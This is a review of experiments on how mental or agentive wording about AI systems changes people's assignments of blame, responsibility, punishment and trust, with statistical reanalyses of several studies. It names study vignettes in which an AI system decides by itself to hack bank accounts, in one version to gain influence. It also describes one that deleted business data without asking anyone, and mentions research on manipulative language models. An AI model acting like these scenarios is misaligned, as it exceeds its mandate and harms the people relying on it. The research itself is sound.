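Hindennach and colleagues tested the effect of mental words using the farm fertiliser story. They randomly assigned about 300 people to five versions and kept the 199 who passed attention checks, about 40 per version. Two versions reproduced Stuart and Kneer's story of the robot Jarvis. The other three were about an "AI model". The baseline version says only that the model manages the fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The mental version adds that the model "can make decisions" and follows the mention of pollution with "The model considers this." The mechanistic version adds that calculations maximise the yield and that the pollution information influences the output.

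Participants first rated how aware and how responsible the system was, each from 1 to 7. They then learned that the AI experts who created it knew about the side effects. After rating the experts in the same way, they rated the system again.

Hindennach and colleagues used ordinal regression because the step from 6 to 7 on such a scale may reflect a larger difference in opinion than the step from 3 to 4. This method assumes that people choose among the seven answers based on a continuous opinion, and it expresses differences in standard deviations of that opinion. Each estimate has a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

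Readers of the mental version rated the system's awareness 0.84 standard deviations higher than baseline readers did (interval 0.41 to 1.28), while readers of the mechanistic version rated it 0.23 higher (interval −0.20 to 0.67). Responsibility ratings differed little. On the first rating, readers of the mental version held the system 0.18 standard deviations more responsible than baseline readers did, but the interval, from −0.38 to 0.72, is consistent with either no effect or a substantial one.

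The paper's best-known claim, that the mental explanation had a "responsibility-concealing effect", is based on the second ratings. After hearing about the experts, baseline readers lowered their rating of the system by 0.43, and readers of the mechanistic version lowered theirs by 0.36. Readers of the mental version barely changed theirs (a rise of 0.03). They also seemed less inclined to blame the experts.

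| Estimate behind the claim | Size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline readers' change in the system's rating | −0.43 | −0.87 to 0.02 |
| How much that change differed for readers of the mental version | 0.46 | −0.17 to 1.08 |
| How much less the experts' rating exceeded the system's first rating, mental version against baseline | −0.54 | −1.21 to 0.11 |

All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. They also fit the possibility that mental words lead readers to hold the people behind a system less responsible.

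The same data contain a stronger comparison that the paper does not report. Hindennach and colleagues compare each explanation with no explanation, but a researcher describing a finding has to choose between two explanations. Readers of the mechanistic explanation rated the experts 1.84 standard deviations above their first rating of the system, while the gap for readers of the mental explanation was 0.90. If the difference between these gaps is about as uncertain as the published estimates, its interval would exclude zero. Choosing the most promising comparison after seeing the results makes a fluke more likely, so this difference is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people and compare the two explanations directly.

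Readers of "The model considers this" also learn that information about the pollution reached the model, while baseline readers do not know whether it did. One of the questions is whether the model was "aware of the potential outcome", so some of the 0.84 may just reflect reading comprehension.

The mechanistic version also mentions the information, but it doesn't close this gap, because "has an influence on the model's output" leaves open whether the pollution counted for or against the fertiliser. Saying that someone considered a danger and then went ahead means that they weighed the danger and decided the risk was worth taking. A mechanistic sentence with the same content might be "The calculation included a penalty for polluted groundwater, and this fertiliser still scored highest." Readers might blame somebody after reading that sentence too.

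Changing the facts had a clearer effect. In the two Jarvis versions, replacing "knows" with "does not know" lowered judgments of the robot's responsibility by 0.81 standard deviations, with an interval from −1.34 to −0.27. A study with groups of this size can therefore detect a large enough change in these judgments.

### How small an effect an experiment can detect

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to the napkin design. In their story, Dr. A.I., a language model from a company called Health A.I., recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people ended up in hospital and one died. In the "agent" version, Dr. A.I. tried to give good advice based on "what it knew" and then "made an error". In the "instrument" version, the advice drew on "the company's data", and the dangerous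 recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I."

Earlier studies had found that agentive grammar increases the responsibility people assign even to radon gas, which nobody thinks has a mind. Petersen and Almor wanted to know whether the effect works differently for AI. If it depends on people thinking of the system as humanlike, it should be weaker among those who know AI well, because they already have some idea of how such a system works and don't need to get one from the text. If the effect comes from grammar alone, experience with AI should make no difference.

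The final sample was 122 students at the University of South Carolina, who rated the AI system, the company and the patients independently on scales up to 100. The average ratings were nearly identical in the two versions. The AI system scored 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. The company scored slightly higher in the agent version (72.1, against 69.3 in the instrument version), although Petersen and Almor had expected the agent version to lower its score.

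How much this rules out depends on the experiment's statistical power, the probability that it will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the conventional 5% threshold for significance, the smallest effect that gives two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people this much power is approximately

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *d* is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. There were 57 readers of the agent version and 65 of the instrument version, so *d* is 2.80 × 0.18, or about 0.51. Ratings of the AI system had a standard deviation of about 35 points. The wording would therefore have had to move the average by about 18 points on the scale for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it.

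An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or seven points, could easily matter in a close case. An experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and reaching 80% power would take nearly 400 people per group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the AI system's responsibility runs from about −12 to +13 points, so a fair-sized effect in either direction is still possible. The interval for the company runs from about −5 to +11, so a large fall in its responsibility is unlikely.

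Petersen and Almor defend their sample size differently. They recalculated the effect size after each new participant and found that it had barely changed over the last fifteen. But a stable estimate can still be far from the true effect, because a running estimate always stabilizes as the sample grows and each new participant counts for less. By the end, each student made up less than 1% of the data.

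They also warn that the averages hide much of the variation in the scores, because many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. In their main analysis, an ordinal regression that accounts for experience with AI, students with little experience held the AI system more responsible in the agent version, while those with more experience tended to hold it less responsible in that version (p = 0.032). These opposite trends would cancel out in the averages, and they fit the idea that the effect depends on seeing the system as humanlike.

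But the evidence for it is weak. Splitting the sample in half by experience would leave about 30 people per version in each half, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than 0.7 standard deviations. The "experienced" students were also not very experienced, since the median self-rating was 10 out of 100.

The evidence for the conclusion about the company is weaker. Petersen and Almor write that all participants held the company less responsible in the agent version, and that the effect was stronger among the more experienced. But their estimates for the wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs (z = −2.01 and z = 2.42), which normally means that an effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. The averages also lean against their claim. These results give little support to the paper's warning that agentive language leads even experienced people to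 excuse AI companies.

Here too, the two versions differ in some of their facts as well as in their wording. Only readers of the agent version learn that Dr. A.I. made an "error", and only readers of the instrument version learn that the data belonged to the company.

Research on factory robots also suggests that experience may matter. According to Petersen and Almor, Kopp and colleagues (2022) found that factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when the description called it Paul and said it waited "patiently" during the lunch break than when it was called UR-5 and switched to idle mode. Kopp and colleagues (2023) could not reproduce this with technology students. They suggest that this was because the students knew more about robots, but the two studies also used somewhat different methods, which could explain the failure instead. Because a human name is a stronger cue than a verb,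 the original result also doesn't show that "waits patiently" would have been enough by itself.

### Blame that moves between people

In the experiments so far, people could assign responsibility to a system or to one company. But several kinds of people contribute to most AI systems, and mental words may not affect how responsible each of them seems in the same way. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by a machine-learning algorithm, for $432,500, after advertising it as "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently reused.

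In the second study of *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020), about 320 online participants read about the making of an AI artwork. One version described the AI as a tool used by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist. Some participants read that the work sold at a prestigious auction house, while others read that it broke copyright law and led to a fine. The study therefore covered both credit and blame, and the effects of the wording did not differ significantly between the two outcomes.

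Participants who read the "agent" version saw the AI as more humanlike and held it more responsible. They held the artist who used the system less responsible, and the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible. When they divided $400,000 in winnings or fines among the humans alone, much as a court would have to, the artist's share fell and the technologist's rose. Perhaps participants who believed that the AI had made the picture by itself regarded the person who built it as the real author.

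One of the reported p-values cannot be right. A t-value expresses a difference relative to its uncertainty. The t-value and the sample size determine the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the wording had no effect.

| Responsibility of | Reported t | Reported p | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 2.59 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Artist | −3.38 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
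| Technologist | 3.16 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |

The values for the artist and the technologist match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The value for the AI system matches neither a one-sided nor a two-sided test, and it is identical to the artist's, so it may be a copying error. The effect for the AI system remains significant after correction but is the weakest of the three, so the evidence that the wording moved responsibility between humans is better than the evidence that it moved any to the AI system.

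In the farm example, calling the model a decision-maker would then shift blame from Shill & Co., which only used it, to whoever built it. In the study by Hindennach and colleagues, however, the experts who built the model seemed to be held less responsible under the mental wording, though the estimate was uncertain. Participants had just read that these experts knew about the pollution, which may have affected their judgments more than the wording did. A developer's lawyers therefore can't assume that saying "the AI decided" will help their client.

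Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differ in the AI's behaviour as well as in vocabulary. The AI in the "agent" version behaves more independently, and they could not separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the words.

### Eight pages about AI in general

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used much longer texts and far more people. Between January and May 2026 they recruited US participants without a computing background, and 815 passed a reading test. Of these, 718 read seven to eight pages of explainers, news features and company announcements about either large language models or recommendation systems such as Netflix's and Amazon's. Each set of texts had two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that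 nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. To measure judgments of responsibility, the questions included six short scenarios each time, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer wrong information about allergies. For each scenario, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. The AI system tended to be ranked as less responsible, with an average rank of about 2.2, where 1 is most responsible and 3 is least. The vocabulary changed its average rank by roughly 0.01.

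A p-value above 0.05 cannot distinguish evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence, so Hou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results are seven times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has an effect of roughly the size the researchers had specified. The researchers count factors above 3 as moderate evidence and those above 10 as strong. Across both technologies, the factors in favour of no effect were 6.7 for the user's responsibility, 6.4 for the developer's and 7.3 for the AI system's. Most of the other outcomes, including fears of losing control over AI, gave similar results.

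These figures depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. For the AI system's responsibility in the language-model texts alone, the factor was 2.8, which is inconclusive. It fell to 1.6 when Hou and colleagues assumed that any effect would be half as large. The study is good evidence against a sizeable effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

To check that one reading session could change people's views, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Views of AI's overall effect on society became 0.4 points more negative on a five-point scale (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), and confidence in safety testing also fell. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its vocabulary.

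For responsibility, though, this check failed. The alarming articles barely changed the rankings of the user and the developer, and the result for the AI system was inconclusive. No text in the study clearly changed the responsibility rankings, so it is unknown whether this measure would have detected an effect of vocabulary. Rankings can miss large changes in blame, because a participant who comes to blame the AI system much more, but still slightly less than the user, gives the same ranking as before. Some scenarios also leave little doubt about who is responsible, such as one in which somebody deliberately uses an AI system to run a disinformation campaign.

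People in the non-anthropomorphic groups still saw some mental words. The reading test for the language-model articles described one model as having "an in-depth reasoning process", apparently in both versions. This would make the two groups' experiences more alike and a difference between them harder to find.

A separate writing task tested whether readers start using anthropomorphic language themselves. Participants described a picture of someone chatting with an AI chatbot before and after reading the articles, and a language model counted the anthropomorphic phrases. The anthropomorphic articles about language models did not lead people to use more of these phrases than the plain versions did, with strong evidence for no difference (a Bayes factor of 18). Hou and colleagues also report "strong evidence" that the catastrophic-risk articles increased participants' use of such phrases, but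 the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which is weak by their own standard.

The power formula shows how this experiment compares with the others. Effects in the table are in standard deviations. The last column shows how agentive or mental wording changed the blame or responsibility people assigned to Mrs Smith or the AI system.

| Experiment | People per version | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | Effect found |
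|---|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky, first study | 116 and 120 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Hindennach and colleagues, first rating | about 40 and 40 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Petersen and Almor | 57 and 65 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Epstein and colleagues, second study | about 160 and 160 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Hou and colleagues, both technologies | 366 and 352 | 0.21 | under 0.05 (estimated) |

Of these experiments, only Hou and colleagues' could reliably detect an effect much smaller than a third of a standard deviation. But it was also the only one in which the wording did not describe the system that participants later judged. Participants read about AI in general, then ranked the parties in scenarios that were worded identically for everyone. This is a reasonable model of a legislator who has read a lot of news about AI. A juror's position is different, because an expert witness who says "the model knew" is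 describing the system that caused the harm.

### When different words carry different facts

Every experiment on AI systems so far has changed some information along with the vocabulary. This is partly because the texts were written carelessly. A more basic difficulty is that a speaker's choice between two true descriptions can itself give the listener information, as Fausey and Boroditsky note, drawing on work by Sher and McKenzie.

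*Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* gives evidence that listeners would be right to draw such conclusions. Participants watched someone cause damage, described what had happened and judged how much the person should pay. Those who thought the damage was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs. Someone who hears "she toppled the candle" therefore has some reason to suspect that the speaker blames Mrs Smith, though not necessarily that she is to blame.

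Court records show the same ambiguity. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Cases whose records contained "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time, compared with 57% for "it burned". The verb may have swayed the jury, or witnesses may have said "burned it" more often when the defendant really had done it.

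Sometimes a change of verb removes a fact. Fausey and Boroditsky cite a case from northern California in which a Spanish-speaking suspect said "se me cayó", roughly "it happened to me that she fell". The interpreter translated this as "I dropped her". According to Posavec, the suspect had been carrying the person on some stairs, and the police officer took the English sentence as a confession. "I dropped her" can describe an accident in ordinary English, but it does not rule out intent as clearly as the Spanish does.

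Whether a rise in blame after a mental word is a bias depends on what the researcher measured. A juror who hears an expert say "the model knew about the pollution" may reasonably assume that the expert has evidence that the model foresaw the harm. If the expert does, the juror who then blames the system more has learned something relevant. But if the expert has only a probe that can tell texts about pollution from other texts, the juror will reach the same judgment for the same reason and will have been misled.

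An experiment could separate the effect of the word "knew" from the effect of the measurement by giving all participants the measurement and only some of them the word. Suppose everyone reads that a pattern associated with pollution was active when the model chose the fertiliser. Half also learn that removing the pattern usually changed the choice, and the other half that it almost never did. Within each half, some participants read one more sentence: "In other words, the model knew." If people treat that sentence as a summary, their blame should depend on whether removing the pattern changed the choice, and the sentence should add little. If the sentence raises blame just as much when removing the pattern almost never changed the choice, people are drawing a conclusion from the word that the measurement does not support.

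## Experiments that give the system more or less of a mind

Other experiments change the system being described instead of the wording. For example, a robot knows about a danger in one story but not in another, or an algorithm has a personality and hobbies in one version but not in the other. Because the facts differ, these experiments cannot isolate the effect of a verb. They test the next step, whether perceiving more of a mind in the system changes how people assign blame. If that effect is weak, mental words could make a system seem much more like a mind without changing verdicts.

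### Early work with robots

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) reviews two early findings. People blamed a humanlike robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. They also gave more of the blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when the autonomous behaviour contributed nothing to the task.

In experiments by Malle and colleagues that Stuart and Kneer review, roughly 60 to 70% of participants felt comfortable blaming artificial agents for violating moral norms. Several of the experiments used the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people onto a track where it will kill one person. Participants blamed robots more than humans for failing to divert it. But when Malle and colleagues compared different kinds of machine, a humanoid robot received about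 as much blame as a human, and machines that looked less human received more.

Shank and DeSanti (2018) used real incidents, such as an AI beauty-contest judge that chose almost exclusively women with lighter skin. The more of a mind participants saw in a system, the more intentional and wrong they considered its action. Stuart and Kneer also report that perceived mind and blame both rose when the text included information about the system's algorithm, which is evidence against the expectation that technical detail stops readers from seeing a mind. Shank and DeSanti measured perceived mind but did not vary it directly, so blaming a system could also lead people to see more of a mind in it.

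### A robot that knows about the pollution

In Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story, what Jarvis knew affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. Knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, and the type of agent for about 4%. Ratings of how wrong the action was did not differ detectably between the three agents. Knowledge may have affected blame somewhat differently for the robot than for the human and the company, but this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). When Hindennach and colleagues reused the two robot versions, knowledge again made the robot seem more responsible.

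Stuart and Kneer also tested whether participants meant "knew" literally. They showed four statements together on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. Someone who thinks a robot knows things only figuratively should prefer the cautious statements for the robot but not for the employee. Participants showed no such preference (p = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer conclude that people mean the word literally, as the strong version of their Slippery Slope hypothesis predicts.

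This conclusion goes further than the test allows. Participants could agree with all four statements at once, and anyone who knows something also has information about it. The quotation marks should have seemed out of place for a human employee, who knows things in the ordinary sense, yet they made no more difference for him than for the robot. Across all participants, ratings of "knew" with and without quotation marks had a correlation of 0.97, though it is this high partly because it combines stories in which Jarvis knew with stories in which he did not. Many participants may have ignored the punctuation. Asking them to pick the one statement that best describes the robot would have been a stricter test. No one has run that test, so a reminder that "knows" is shorthand might still work.

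In half the versions, heavy rain happens to dilute the fertiliser and nobody falls ill. People normally blame someone more when a risk ends in harm, but participants blamed the robot less when the groundwater made people sick than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that readers hold back from blaming the robot after serious harm because they are looking for a human who can answer for it, and blaming the robot would end that search too early.

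Stuart and Kneer could not check this, because their participants rated only Jarvis. If the explanation is right, blame for Shill & Co. should rise as blame for the robot falls. Readers should also blame a machine more when the story includes a human culprit. Carro and Lagnado came close to testing this second prediction with a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money. In a later experiment, they added a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants rated the developer's blame at about 82 out of 100 and the AI system's at 68, compared with 74 for the system in the earlier experiment without the developer. The predicted rise did not appear, though the small fall means little because different people took part in the two experiments.

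The effect may not be real. The difference between the harmful and harmless outcomes had a p-value of 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it did not, and neither would be significant after correcting for two comparisons. The effect also conflicts with other research. Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, found that people judge machines mainly by the harm they do, and humans by a combination of harm and intention. According to Stuart and Kneer, Hong (2020) found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and that the gap was wider when the harm was greater.

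Stuart and Kneer have much better evidence that, when harm occurs, people blame the robot less than they blame a human or a company for the same decision (p < 0.007 in every comparison). This result is also more useful to courts, which will rarely hear cases about pollution that made nobody ill.

### An algorithm with a dog

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, aimed to vary perceived mind directly but began with a correlational study. Each of 180 participants read three stories based on real incidents, including one in which photo software labelled pictures of African American people as gorillas. They rated the AI system's capacities to plan, decide and feel, then divided up the responsibility, giving an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI system. The AI system's share was 3.8 percentage points higher, and the company's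 3.0 points lower, for each additional point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale. This study does not show that perceived mind lowered the company's share, because people who already wanted to excuse the company might have been more inclined to see a mind in its software.

In the second study, 163 participants read about either a university that allocated COVID-19 vaccines badly or the censorship of important news. Half of them read a version that gave the AI system a biography. The vaccine algorithm, for example, was called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who likes coffee, reads, hikes and has a dog. This time participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The biography raised the AI system's score from 2.36 to 3.03 (p = 0.02). The company's score also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 0.04 to a rise of 0.83,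 so the biography is very unlikely to have meaningfully reduced the company's fault score.

Joo changed the grammar along with the facts. Tay "determined the order" in which medical workers would receive the vaccine, whereas the program without a biography "was used to determine" it. The second phrase implies that somebody used the program. Some of the extra blame for Tay may therefore come from the same kind of agentive wording that raised blame for Mrs Smith, rather than from its biography.

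In the third study, 101 participants considered a case in which a video company's AI system showed violent clips to a three-year-old. They again had to divide a fixed total of responsibility, this time between the system, the team managing it, the programmer, the company and the government. When the system was called Tony and described as liking to play the guitar and having "situational awareness", its share was 10.2%, compared with 5.8% for a nameless algorithm. The company's share was 23.2% with Tony and 29.5% with the algorithm. Joo reports p-values of 0.04 and 0.045 from one-sided tests, but two-sided tests would give about 0.09 for both.

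Participants also doubted that Tony had much of a mind. They read that Tony "can make intentional decisions", but rated his agency only 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 for the algorithm. Joo therefore compared systems in which people see very little mind with systems in which they see slightly more. Perceived mind could have a larger effect on blame for a system whose mind people find more convincing.

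### How the scale can create a blame shift

Joo found that participants blamed the company less only when they had to divide 100% of the blame, and warns that the results depend on how blame is measured. Carro and Lagnado summarise Joo's paper as finding that mind perception "diminishes accountability for the human agent", but do not mention how blame was measured.

The averages from Joo's second study show how a party's fault rating can rise even though its score on a forced-share scale would fall. The table converts the averages into shares by subtracting 1 from each, so that "not at all" at fault counts as zero, and dividing the result by the total for all four parties.

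| Party | Rating without biography | Rating with biography | Share without biography | Share with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

Every rating is higher with the biography, but every share except the AI system's is lower. The company's blame grew by about 9% while total blame grew by 11%, so the company's share fell. A researcher who had collected only shares would report that the biography shifted blame from the company to the AI system, although participants blamed the company, if anything, more. Participants asked to divide 100% of the blame might give different shares from these, which are converted from average ratings, but they would still have to lower one party's share to raise another's.

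The need to offset Tony's extra 4.4 points explains only some of what happened in Joo's third study. If the other parties' shares had shrunk in proportion, the company's would have fallen from 29.5% to 28.1%. It fell to 23.2%, while the programmer's share rose by almost three points. The company's additional fall of about five points could be a real change of opinion, but its figure is uncertain enough (a standard error of about 3.6 points) that the fall could also be chance.

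Forced shares are still the right measure for some legal questions, because jurors who apportion fault have to work in percentages. A company whose share falls may pay less, even if jurors condemn it as strongly as before. The AI system cannot be one of the parties, so it matters where its share goes. Nguyen and colleagues collected 97 allocations in which mock jurors had given the AI system some fault, then told the jurors to leave the system out. In 71 of them, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than before, so the company that deployed the system did not take on all of the system's share. Much of this increase was proportional rescaling. But in 26 of the 95 allocations where rescaling was possible, the victim or the user received more than their proportional part.

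### AI agents that choose their own methods

Newer studies describe systems that act on their own, as current AI agents do. Carro and Lagnado varied how much of a bank-hacking scheme came from the AI system rather than its user. The table gives the average blame scores out of 100.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI system to hack banks | 47 | 87 |
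| The user asks for money and the AI system decides to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| The AI system wants more influence and decides to hack banks to get it | 73 | 49 |

From the first version to the second, blame falls for the user and rises for the AI system on independent scales, a shift that Joo's biographies did not produce. But the user orders a crime in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second, so most people would blame the user less whatever they thought of the machine. The last two versions are a better test of how mind affects blame. Giving the system an ambition of its own, in addition to the choice of method, did not increase the blame it received.

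Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles. An AI system asked a human to make money, and the human decided to hack banks. The human's blame score was 94, while an AI system that had made the same decision scored 74. The party that had only asked for money scored 26 if it was an AI system and 50 if it was a human. People blamed an AI system less than a human in both roles, which is consistent with what Stuart and Kneer found after actual harm.

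The experiment closest to interpretability research split the AI system into two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user again asked only for money, but the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, while the language model scored 70 and the tool 79. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the parts, leaving less for the human, even though the scales were independent and blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. If they are right, a mechanistic report that lists a system's components could shift blame away from people without using any mental words. The comparison again relies on separately recruited groups, and the later group was about eight years older on average, so the result should be tested by randomly assigning people to the two descriptions. Splitting the system made no notable difference to blame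 when the user had ordered the hacking.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) also found that blaming one party can reduce blame for another. Its 628 participants judged driving, medical and military accidents to which a human and an autonomous machine had both contributed. In the last of three studies, blaming either one reduced blame for the other. But the amount of blame depended on which had broken a norm, not on which was human. A company could therefore benefit more from evidence that its system broke a norm than from evidence that the system has a mind.

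People differ in whether they blame a generative AI system at all. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of mock jurors gave it some fault in at least one of their two cases. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to an AI system "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another assigned the system 35% in the same case but noted that it could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it. Both jurors had read the same description but disagreed about how independent the system was.

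Most people seem to hold the company primarily responsible for a chatbot's conduct. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative behaviour by language models, reports that in a scenario about simulated authority, 22 participants named the company as responsible, eight named the language model and two named the user. Participants were more likely to hold the model or the users responsible when they considered the manipulation normal or had not noticed it.

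How much of a mind people see in a system also only partly predicts how responsible they hold it. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Systems with more perceived agency tended to score higher on moral agency, but the two rankings differed. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, ranked first among the AI systems for planning and self-control but fairly low for moral agency. A self-driving Tesla ranked first among them for moral agency, at about the level of a chimpanzee but below the corporation. The Tesla may have ranked above Cicero because a car can kill someone and a Diplomacy program can't.

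### Who should be punished and who should pay

People may want to punish a machine even when they think it has hardly any mind. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021), 3,315 US residents read about an offence by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. They rated the offender's awareness, responsibility and deserved punishment on four-point scales, scored here from 0 to 3. The machines averaged 0.54 for awareness but 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for punishment. The humans averaged 1.92, 2.34 and 2.41.

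These participants doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or satisfy the need for retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay damages. They thought a machine could learn from its mistakes, so by "punishment" they might have meant something like retraining. But belief in such reform was essentially uncorrelated with the wish to punish (−0.02), whereas belief in deterrence was correlated with it (0.34). The wish to punish is hard to explain as a practical proposal, and it evidently persists even when people think a machine has little mind.

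Lima, Cha and colleagues also asked about the people and organisations around the machine. When the machine was completely autonomous rather than supervised, participants held its supervisor less responsible and everyone else, including the manufacturer, more responsible. Epstein and colleagues found a similar shift in responsibility from the artist who used an AI system to the technologist who created its algorithm.

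Developers fare even worse when people are asked who should pay damages. Lima and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in 37 scenarios taken from the book by Hidalgo and colleagues. Participants expected both to pay, but developers to pay more. The amounts varied widely between scenarios, partly because some seemed morally worse than others and only some had victims. Lima and Cha (2025), in *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm*, report that developers bore the largest share in most cases.

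*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who blamed both developers and users heavily in every scenario. Whether the AI system was explainable made no difference to how much they blamed the system, its developers or its users. This result concerns whether an explanation is available, so it does not show that an explanation in mental words would lead to the same blame as a mechanistic explanation of the same decision.

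## Effects on trust and on moral status

A description of an AI system can influence people before the system harms anyone. If a manager at Shill & Co. reads that a model "understands" groundwater, he may stop checking its recommendations, and a jury may later have to decide whether that was reasonable. A report that the model was "desperate" raises the separate question of whether anyone owes the model anything.

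### Anthropomorphic product descriptions

Critics of anthropomorphic language often warn that it leads people to trust AI systems too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this on 954 people with 16 invented products, including a personal assistant, a drone and a system for legal recommendations. They wrote two short descriptions of each product, one anthropomorphic and one plain. Participants saw the products in eight pairs of the same kind, always with an anthropomorphic description of one and a plain description of the other, and chose the one they would be more likely to trust. (One group judged only which product would give its users better output, with much the same results.)

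The researchers used four categories of anthropomorphic wording. After a first study, they swapped the categories between products and repeated the experiment with new participants. The table shows how often people placed more trust in the product with the anthropomorphic description. If wording made no difference, every figure would be close to 50%.

| Category | What the wording attributes to the product | First study | Second study |
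|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | Knowing, believing, deciding | 56.5% | 49.8% |
| Agency | Collecting, monitoring, choosing | 47.3% | 55.0% |
| Biological metaphor | Neurons, synapses | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| Communicator | Being asked things and telling things | 51.6% | 51.1% |

Overall, participants chose the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51.0%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 49.6% to 52.4%, so any average effect is small.

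The apparent exception, 56.5% for "cognizer" wording, seems to depend on the products described. This wording is the closest to the vocabulary of interpretability reports. In the first study, it described recommender systems and personal assistants. When the second study described the same products with "agency" wording, participants chose the anthropomorphic descriptions 55.0% of the time. "Cognizer" wording made no difference for tutoring and shopping apps.

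In the first study by Inie and colleagues, participants chose each of two rival legal products, Judy and JurisDecide, slightly more often when its description was plain, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 177 people who read the anthropomorphic description of JurisDecide, 88 (50%) chose it, compared with 78 of the 138 (57%) who read the plain one. Inie and colleagues report that participants preferred the plain description of Judy but the anthropomorphic description of JurisDecide, but this reversal is an artefact of the unequal group sizes.

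The evidence that age matters is also weak. Age was the only one of five personal characteristics associated with people's preferences (p = 0.048). The 26 participants aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred anthropomorphic descriptions, while the 37 over 65 strongly preferred plain ones. It seems unlikely that people's preferences would reverse at 66.

Participants had to choose one product from each pair, and some said they distrusted both and picked the one that could do less damage. The study therefore can't show whether anthropomorphic descriptions make people trust a product enough to use it.

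Some participants misunderstood the plain descriptions. One would trust an email assistant with their data "more than any AI", because its description mentioned "automatic pattern matching" instead of artificial intelligence. Another expected a legal product to be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks", but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". A mechanistic report could mislead jurors in the same way if they don't realise it is about an AI system.

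Labels can influence attitudes even without a mental verb. Langer and colleagues studied in a 2022 paper whether it matters if an automated decision-making system is called a "computer program", an "algorithm" or "AI". Inie and colleagues cite the paper as part of the evidence that terminology has some influence. A label such as "AI" identifies a kind of technology that many people already have opinions about.

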